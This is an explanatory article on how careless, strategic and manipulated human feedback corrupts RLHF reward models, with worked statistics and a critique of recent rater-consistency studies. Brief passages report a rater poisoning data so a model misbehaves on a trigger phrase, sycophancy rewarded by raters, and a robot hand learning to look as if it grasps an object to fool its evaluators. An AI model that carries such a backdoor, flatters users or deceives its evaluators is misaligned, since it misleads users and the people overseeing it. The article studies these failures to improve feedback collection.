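# Unreliable human feedback in AI alignment: careless, strategic and manipulated answers

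## How people's answers are used to train and govern AI

Human feedback is any human judgement that a developer uses to train an AI system, evaluate it, or set rules for it. Most commonly, a person compares two outputs from an AI model and picks the better one. Developers rely on these judgements because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one when they see both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built on this idea. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and later to summarise text. By 2023 it was the main way to turn a language model, which only continues a text, into an assistant.

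### One comparison, from click to model

Suppose someone asks a model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model writes two replies. Reply A is short and gives about three days, if the rice was refrigerated soon after cooking. Reply B is longer and friendlier, includes a tip about airtight tubs, and wrongly gives two weeks. A rater (a person paid to judge AI outputs) picks A.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used people's answers to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good behaviour, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of four outputs gives six comparisons.

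Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. They often build it from the language model itself, with one extra layer on top. Training adjusts the network to give higher numbers to the replies people picked than to the ones they passed over. Training on the rice comparison raises the number for A and lowers the number for B. The comparison doesn't record why the rater chose A, so the network is adjusted in the same way whether the rater knew about rice or just likes short replies.

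In the last stage, the language model writes replies to about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the language model towards replies that score well. This stage uses no human labels. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what the raters saw.

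Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained on human judgements, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. But a few dozen people had supplied those judgements, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model's behaviour reflected the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Those people's mistakes influenced the model as much as their correct judgements did.

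### Turning choices into scores

Between the clicks and the scores stands a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. With a gap of 0, each reply should get 50% of choices. With a gap of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), so the higher-scoring reply should get about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

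Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice shifts the scores in proportion to how improbable the formula had made it. If two replies' scores differ by 3, a choice for the better reply widens the gap with a strength of about 0.05, while a choice for the worse one narrows it with a strength of about 0.95. One wrong click on an easy pair like this therefore has about twenty times the effect of one right click. The gap stays the same if right clicks outnumber wrong ones by about twenty to one, and shrinks if wrong clicks are more common than that.

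The formula also assumes that a stable score lies behind people's choices, which is doubtful. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can become circular when the choices get complex (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and reduce many qualities to one number.

Two later methods train the language model directly on people's answers, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from comparisons and scores each reply by how much its probability has changed since the start of training. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single replies that someone has marked desirable or undesirable, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *KTO*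 that it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They recommend single ratings partly because these are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. The most plentiful ratings come from ordinary users, whom no developer has screened or trained.

### Who answers, and what for

Paid raters supply the most controlled feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how laboratories buy it through vendors in weekly batches, with long written instructions for the raters. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Anthropic still buys such work in 2026. It writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation,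 and adversarial testing", the last of which means trying to make the model misbehave. Reviewers judge several responses to the same prompt on quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, according to an Anthropic notice on how it trains its models. OpenAI also has vendors and experienced professionals create training data, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though it describes examples of professional work there and does not mention ratings.

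Users are another, far larger source of feedback. The European Union's AI Act has led developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anthropic states in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that chats may be used for training when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise consents. OpenAI's summary covers interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, unless users opt out. Neither summary singles out the ratings themselves. ChatGPT has also shown users two replies side by side and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that a company may train on such choices or use them only to compare its models, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

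People also compare models' replies on leaderboard websites run by third parties. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor sees replies from two models and votes for one or declares a tie, and the votes feed a public ranking. The votes are therefore primarily evaluation data. Neither laboratory lists leaderboard votes in its training summary. Anthropic states in its system card that it takes some figures for competitors' models from public leaderboards, but it doesn't specify whether any of these figures are based on votes.

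Members of the public can also influence a model without rating its replies, by answering an oversight question, which asks whether an AI's conduct, or a rule for it, is acceptable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company has made many changes to the Model Spec, the document that contains its rules, in response to public feedback. It gathers this feedback through forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", including public consultations. Written rules then reach the model through training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn, through reinforcement learning, to reason before they answer, which lets them follow the company's guidelines and policies. Anthropic likewise trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Answers to oversight questions affect a model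 more slowly than a rater's click does. OpenAI's staff read and interpret them and approve the final wording of the rules, so an answer, good or bad, has an effect only if they act on it.

It is hard to say how much of the training signal still comes from people. In September 2026, Axios reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed preference data among the material it used for Claude Opus 5, but did not state how much of it came from people.

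### How an answer goes wrong

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the flaws of RLHF when little public work had catalogued them. It sorted them by stage: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, and using the reward model to train the language model. It called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, though it acknowledged that the line between the two is not sharp. The tractable problems included careless mistakes by raters and sabotage by an individual rater. The fundamental ones included people's inability to judge very hard tasks at the feedback stage, the attempt to express a whole society's preferences in one score at the reward-model stage, and the possibility that a model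 learns the wrong goal from perfectly correct scores at the training stage. The survey predates the wider use of AI supervision, but its division by stage remains useful because a fault in the feedback still passes through both later stages.

Within the feedback itself, at least five different things can go wrong, and the rice question can illustrate them all.

A rater may have no opinion on the question being asked. Many people, for example, will never have thought about whether a model should have refused to answer without a food-safety warning, but they will pick an option anyway. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude. Other people form a view on the spot, called a constructed preference, which might have been different if the question had been worded differently.

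A rater may also be able to form an opinion but not bother to do so. Casper and colleagues point out that raters paid per item have a reason to cut corners, and the quickest way to get through many comparisons is to click without reading.

Sometimes a rater pastes both replies into a chatbot and copies out its verdict, so the developer gets a machine's judgement after paying for a human's. Casper and colleagues already saw this habit spreading among online workers in 2023.

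A respondent may also misreport strategically. Someone who wants models to be briefer in general might choose reply A, the shorter one, while privately thinking B is better, because a vote for A pushes the model toward brevity. Strategic answers meant to cause harm are called poisoning. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who prefers harmful output whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, so that the finished model misbehaves when given that phrase. In 2023 they were unsure how feasible this was.

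Finally, an attentive and sincere rater can be wrong. Reply B sounds knowledgeable, and a rater who knows little about rice may believe it. In a 2022 experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time to check them.

All five problems look the same in the data, where each row records only that someone preferred one reply to another, but their remedies have little in common. A trick question can catch a rater who doesn't read, but it won't identify one who reads carefully and believes the two-week claim.

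### Errors that cancel and errors that pile up

The damage depends less on how many answers are wrong than on whether they are wrong in the same direction.

When errors are random, a developer can make up for them by collecting more comparisons. Suppose 73% of careful raters would prefer reply A, a score gap of 1, but one comparison in five is recorded the wrong way round (a flip rate of 20%). The share recorded for A is then 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 64%. Reply A still wins, but its lead in the scores falls from 1 to about 0.57, so the developer needs more comparisons to be sure of it. More comparisons stop helping only when the flip rate reaches 50%, because the record is then pure noise. A reward model can average out random errors even if every pair receives a single vote, because it fits one set of scores to thousands of similar pairs at once.

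If each of eleven raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing the right reply, the majority gets it right about 92% of the time. But if the wrong reply has a friendly tone that misleads 70% of people, the majority of eleven gets it wrong about 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost certain to get it wrong. When most people are misled in the same way, hiring more raters makes their error look like a consensus.

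Raters often make the same errors. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters, for example when instructions lead people to favour evasive replies. Lambert lists biases towards long answers, certain formatting and whatever the opening words suggest. Lambert also lists sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter people. Human raters reward sycophancy, and it led OpenAI to roll back an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

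Oversights can have the same effect even when evaluators' tastes are unbiased. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always recognise that type A actions are worth 1. In 40% of cases they see type B actions as worth 10, and in the other 60% they overlook the benefit and value them at 0. Even by the evaluators' own valuations, B averages 4, four times as much as A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A the higher score, and collecting more comparisons would not correct this.

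Developers can address an error of this kind by changing what people see or what they are asked. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers tried to teach a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, where it looked as though it was reaching for the object. More viewers shown the same renderings would have approved too, but a second camera angle might have revealed that the hand wasn't reaching for the object.

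## Asking questions on which people have an opinion

Suppose a developer asks members of the public an oversight question: "Should an AI system that does a company's bookkeeping report suspected fraud to the police without asking anyone first?" Most people will tick yes or no if those are the only boxes. Some of their answers will be non-attitudes, with no opinion behind them, and some will be constructed preferences, formed on the spot. Other people will have a firm opinion but on a different question, because they took "suspected" to mean "all but proven" when the developer meant "possible". The developer can detect the first two problems by asking the same people again and seeing whether their answers change. A misunderstood word is harder to find, because people who misunderstand it tend to do so every time.

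### Answering without an opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

Converse found that people's answers four years apart matched as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, the figures almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which under 20% of the electorate had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. Other questions fitted the model less well, and people who had brought up a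 subject unprompted gave steadier answers about it. Researchers still disagree on how much of the instability in answers comes from people having no opinion and how much from vague questions or mixed feelings.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*. Drawing on later survey work, they explain that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The fraud question is likely to get such answers, since few people have worked alongside an AI bookkeeper. Someone might say yes in March and no in May without having reconsidered the question. To detect this, the developer has to repeat the question after enough time or enough other questions that people can't just recall their first answer.

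People can also change their answers when choosing between two AI replies, a more concrete task than taking a position on electricity policy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI replies and judged some of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of the 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a small sample, and a changed answer doesn't prove that someone had no opinion, since two replies can be almost equally good. But a single "slightly better" rating is weak evidence of what the same person would choose a few days later.

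### Opinions formed while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and build one when asked. In the experiments behind this idea that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people chose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of the equivalent 10% mortality rate. The order of presentation and irrelevant alternatives also affected choices. Some people picked A over B in a direct choice, then scored B higher on a numerical scale. If raters of AI replies do the same, a developer who collects comparisons could train on the opposite preference from one who collects ratings.

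The fraud question is easy to tilt in this way. "Should the AI alert the authorities to a suspected crime?" makes people think of victims, while "Should the AI send a client's private records to the police on a suspicion?" makes them think of privacy, though the AI might be doing the same thing in both cases. The preceding questions matter too, since someone who has just answered three questions about pension scandals will probably favour reporting more than someone who has just answered three about surveillance.

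To test for this, a developer can write two versions of a question that differ only in wording and give each version to a random half of the respondents. This costs little, but it reveals only shifts in the average answer. Asking the same people both versions, some days apart, also reveals which of them changed their answers. To test for order effects, the developer can shuffle the questions, or show a rater the same two replies again with their positions swapped. A rater who picks the left-hand reply both times is choosing by its position on the screen.

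An answer that fails such a test can still be informative. The political scientist John Zaller argues that people hold a mixture of considerations about a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone who favours reporting fraud under three wordings out of four has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. But if a developer uses only one wording and it pushes most people the same way, adding respondents won't cancel out the shared error.

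### One word, several meanings

Developers often ask raters which reply is more "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. In the bookkeeping case, the developer might ask whether the AI behaved "responsibly". An accountant could take that to mean following the reporting procedure, while a former victim of fraud could take it to mean stopping the theft. The two might give different answers even if they agree completely about what the AI should do.

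Repeating the question won't expose this, because each answer expresses a real and stable preference about something the developer didn't ask. The accountant will give the same answer next week and with the questions in another order, and probably also if the developer replaces "responsibly" with "in a responsible way".

Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed this combination of steadiness and disagreement when they scored how similar two AI responses were. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, in reversed order, their scores never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet they agreed only modestly with each other about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they had different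 ideas of what "similar" means or shared the same idea and weighed the details differently.

A developer can learn more by comparing groups. In differential item functioning analysis, researchers match people from two groups who answered the rest of the questionnaire alike and check whether they differ on one question. If accountants and nurses agree about which AI conduct is honest, legal and harmful but disagree about which is "responsible", they probably understand that word differently. They might also understand it the same way and disagree about the conduct, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria.

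When groups answer a question differently, the remedy depends on the reason. If they hold different values, a developer may want a model that reflects both, but if they read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar ambiguity about scores. A person who consistently gives low scores may use the scale harshly, or may belong to a community that the models serve badly, and the data could not separate the two. The ambiguity made almost no difference to how the models ranked, since raw scores and scores adjusted for each person's habits gave nearly the same order.

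### Evidence from two sets of ratings

Few collections of human feedback contain similar items rated by the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that do. One was PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no definition of a good reply.

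The other collection, *PluriHarms*, uses something closer to an oversight question. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 raters in the United States score 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be to answer them helpfully.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items. They called a person's scores for a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

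Both counts include people who did nothing odd. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 have identical replies, and a rater may reasonably score two different replies differently. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of these pairs Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. Their appendix shows that in at least 106 of the 240 cases counted as "inconsistent", the rater's judgements differed in the direction the researchers considered correct. That leaves at most 134 doubtful cases, or a fifth of the 673 observations.

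They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, many of which probably compare different replies to the same prompt.

#### Repeated ratings in PRISM

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. They sorted the 44 remaining cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

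| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Misread task or reply | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

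The startling "Hello" scores come from only 44 cases, all included because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves. Kirk and colleagues provide a better idea of that. When a participant's prompt drew identical replies, usually from closely related models, the participant's scores for them differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. One person scored three identical greetings 97, 93 and 97. When different people rated the same reply to the same prompt, their scores differed by an average of 35.4 points.

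The labels are also less informative than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned them themselves, and they labelled all 18 greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about them. They then cite the close link between content type and label as support for their categories, although content type had helped determine the labels. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, so the sample has little bearing on the questions that worry them most.

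People may not have given these scores on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model together, and some of these pairs may have been identical. Someone who gives 50 and 100 to identical texts on the same screen has more likely slipped or stopped reading than changed their mind.

#### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 observations, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

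Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to the wording. But nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same request twice, so we can't tell how far the scores would have moved if the wording had stayed the same. Across all raters, the reactor request averaged 79.6 in the first wording and 64.7 in the second, which suggests that the wording, or some real difference between the requests, shifted the ratings in a common direction. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were nearly the same (48.2 and 49.3), which looks more like random error.

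The requests may not have been equivalent either. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request in rising order of harm, and kept up to two from each set. Two similar requests in the final list may therefore have been written to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey with two reworded pairs and found a statistically significant shift for one pair, but only 15 people took part.

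#### Verdicts that flipped

The most consequential claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters changes what the group considers harmful. To measure a rater's inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

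where the random sets contain as many scores as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random from all their answers. Raters with lower ratios gave higher harm scores (a correlation of −0.65), and the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

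This may be because people who score everything near 100 have little room to vary. The ratio partly corrects for this, because such a rater's random sets also vary little. It doesn't correct for a rater who gives high scores to every request on an alarming theme and low scores elsewhere. Suppose two raters each have random sets with an average variance of 800. On five requests about self-harm, one gives 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, for a variance of 14 and a ratio of about 0.02. The other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 800 and a ratio of 1. By this measure, the first rater is highly consistent and the second is no more consistent than on random sets.

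But Li and colleagues chose requests that range from harmless to dangerous, so the second rater may be the one who read them properly. A rater who scores by topic alone gets both a low ratio and a high average, which could explain much of the correlation between consistency and severity.

The headline numbers also overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, and dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The verdicts come from a simulation in which panels of five raters voted on whether a request scored above 50. In the appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% figure is the sum of the two, but removing inconsistent raters would cause only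 the first set of reversals. Li and colleagues had also filled the list with borderline requests, where a small shift is enough to change a majority.

Seventeen reversals would still matter to a developer who uses such verdicts to decide what a model refuses. But the data don't show that the stricter verdicts are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

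#### Objections to the argument

Inattention is a good explanation for the most extreme examples of inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistency persists among raters who passed attention checks, which are questions included to catch people who aren't reading. The PluriHarms raters had all passed three, and they gave clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7, so most of them were evidently reading and understood the scale. But they scored 150 requests in a session that typically lasted over an hour, and one lapse is enough to produce a 100 and a 0 on a pair of similar requests.

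Another objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable answers, for example with an extended Bradley–Terry model that estimates each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that different faults need different treatment, and that a developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it but rewrite a question whose wording sways people. They also argue that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction. Both points are reasonable in principle, but the researchers concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data. Their labels can therefore guide treatment only if the developer has built repeated and reworded questions into the survey.

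Defenders of current practice might add that errors average out over many ratings, that RLHF works well enough, and that AI supervision is replacing human ratings anyway. Averaging fails if errors share a direction, though the evidence that they do is weaker than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the effect on trained models. They also note that developers check AI judges against human answers, so an AI judge that agrees with people's non-attitudes would pass.

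### Choosing and testing questions

A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking about concrete cases, such as "An AI bookkeeper finds that a manager has paid €40,000 to a company the manager secretly owns. Should it tell the finance director, the police or nobody?" Respondents then have to imagine fewer details than if they were asked about "suspected fraud". Ghafouri and colleagues similarly advise splitting "helpful" or "high quality" into narrower criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, and illustrating them with examples.

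The support for this advice is indirect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters agreed more about whether two responses were similar in form (0.606) than about whether they were similar overall (0.373), but they agreed slightly less about whether they were similar in meaning (0.329). Narrowing a question helps less if the narrower question is still abstract. But an answer about a concrete case, such as one crooked manager, doesn't establish a rule for all fraud, so the developer has to ask about several cases and work out what the answers have in common.

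People with no opinion also need a way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it, and suggest that frequent use may mean the question is unclear. They cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" greatly changed the distribution of answers, which implies that many people had been choosing an answer only because they had to. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test the option on ratings of AI.

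An extra option also gives raters another way to disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of AI answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. A tie is a judgement that two answers are equally good, so a form should keep it separate from "cannot judge". Raters who could judge may be tempted to choose "cannot judge" to finish early.

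Repeated questions have the most direct evidence behind them because they measure stability instead of assuming it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that 15 to 20 repeats are needed to judge one person's consistency. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Adding reworded versions of 10 to 15% of the items raises the overhead to between 15 and 25%. A ten-question public consultation is too short to hide a repeat, so its organisers would have to contact some respondents again a week or two later.

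Even a small check of this kind can change how researchers use their data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, repeat sessions showed how unstable the "slightly better" choices were, so the researchers tested their models only on the pairs that people had called "much better".

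## Detecting careless answers and measuring random error

Wording a question well doesn't help if the rater doesn't read it. Suppose a rater has 200 pairs of AI replies to compare, including the pair about cooked rice. Reading both of those replies and checking how long cooked rice keeps might take three minutes, while clicking on one takes three seconds. A developer can catch some of the raters who click without reading and estimate how much random error the remaining answers contain.

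### Why people save effort

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one, to surveys. Respondents who satisfice mildly think about the question but stop at the first answer that seems reasonable, while those who satisfice strongly don't think about it at all and might agree with every statement, give everything the same score or pick at random. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is hard and when the respondent has little ability or motivation to answer it.

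Paying raters per task weakens their motivation to answer carefully. At $0.50 per comparison, a rater who spends two minutes on each one earns $15 an hour, while a rater who spends 20 seconds earns $90.

Time limits and poor instructions can have the same effect on people who want to do the job properly. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union campaigns for these workers, and its survey didn't measure their errors. But replacing a rater won't help if the timer allows 40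 seconds for three minutes of reading.

### Attention checks

The most direct attention check tells people which answer to give, for example "please select 'Slightly disagree' below". A subtler one looks like an ordinary question about hobbies, but an instruction halfway through the paragraph tells people to ignore the question. Other checks ask people what a text they have just seen was about. All of these can catch people who skip the text, but a rater may read the check and still skip the two long replies above it. AI systems can also pass many of these checks.

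Published failure rates vary widely, partly because the checks differ. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, a survey about AI in court rulings, excluded 616 of its 2,000 participants (31%) for failing either of two checks. It cites earlier work in which 5–9% failed simple checks and about 60% failed demanding ones. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 4% of people failed the first check, and 24% of those who reached the second failed it.

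Failure rates also depend on where respondents are recruited. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* kept anyone who passed two out of three checks. This rule removed almost nobody from the recruitment platforms MTurk and Prolific, but between a fifth and a quarter of those from Qualtrics. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which check was used and who took it.

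Some people fail attention checks even though they have read the question. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber, Roßmann and Gummer concluded that 61% of those who failed their check seemed to have done so on purpose. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying, and more people complied when the survey gave an understandable reason for the check. Layout also causes false alarms. YouGov found that a line break before the instruction lowered the pass rate by about 7 percentage points.

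*Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether people who fail attention checks are actually inattentive. It analysed 66 rounds of online experiments with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom had failed a check. The experimental treatments still affected those who failed, so at least some of them were paying attention. The average effect among them was about a third as large as among those who passed, and 22 of the 66 effects were statistically significant in the expected direction. Questions about what people had just read were best at separating those who responded more strongly to the treatments from those who responded less, while the hidden-instruction checks made no measurable difference.

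Respondents often pass one check and fail another. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalysed a survey with four checks. Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each check, but the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same people passed each time.

Nakamura and Imai also reanalysed an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% answered each question correctly on the first attempt, but only 65.6% got all three right. They estimated that 83.6% had taken in the tips. These figures roughly fit a model in which people who took in the tips answer each question correctly 92% of the time and everyone else does so a third of the time. Under this model, someone who took in the tips has only a 78% (0.92³) chance of getting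 all three right.

This kind of estimate needs at least three checks whose errors are unrelated after accounting for attentiveness and background characteristics. Three trick questions with the same confusing layout would fail that condition. The method estimates how many people were attentive overall but does not determine whether a particular person was.

Excluding everyone who fails the checks can change whose views a survey represents. In the 68-country survey, the people excluded were disproportionately young, male and less educated. Failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye but much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. The researchers took the demographic differences as a sign that the checks worked, since such groups typically fail more often. Rettig and Blom (2024) warn that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample, and recommend shorter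 questions that people of different abilities will read. Even if the excluded answers are worse, the remaining ones may still misrepresent the public. For example, a consultation on whether an AI bookkeeper should report fraud could get more careful answers but hear from a narrower range of people.

### Hidden questions with known answers

A developer can also mix in tasks that look like the rest of the work but have a known right answer. For example, a task might compare two replies, one saying that cooked rice keeps for three days in the fridge and the other saying two months. This tests the judgement the developer is paying for, so it can catch someone who reads every instruction but skips the replies. It also catches people who don't know how long rice keeps, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether someone was careless or lacked that knowledge.

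Workers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) rated how true statements were, and the quality checks included statements whose truth was already known. Of everyone who started, about half abandoned the task and 12% to 22%, depending on the scale, failed the checks. Among those who stayed, the failure rate was 26% on a three-level scale, 30% on a six-level scale and 47% on a 100-level scale. Workers had no obvious reason to care less about the truth when the scale had more levels, so some of these failures probably came from difficulty with the scale.

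Questionnaires apply the same idea with less effort by including statements that almost nobody can truthfully agree with. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these, including "I have never brushed my teeth", on 357 Swiss conscripts. The researchers randomly assigned the conscripts to answer a 60-item personality questionnaire carefully, carelessly in the last third, or carelessly throughout, and told the careless groups to avoid being caught. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of the careful group, the three statements caught 35% of the partly careless conscripts and 47% of the fully careless ones.

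Because most raters are careful, a 5% false alarm rate can flag almost as many careful raters as careless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are careless throughout. The statements would catch 47 of them and also flag 45 of the 900 careful raters. If the developer flags only raters who fail two separate tests, and the failures are independent, it would flag only about 2 careful raters but catch just 22 careless ones.

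Data collectors sometimes remove raters only after repeated failures. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers collected comparisons of AI replies and removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality or performance checks. Raters also had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, so the researchers could check their work even when a comparison had no right answer. The explanations revealed raters who had pasted in the same text or seemed to have used AI.

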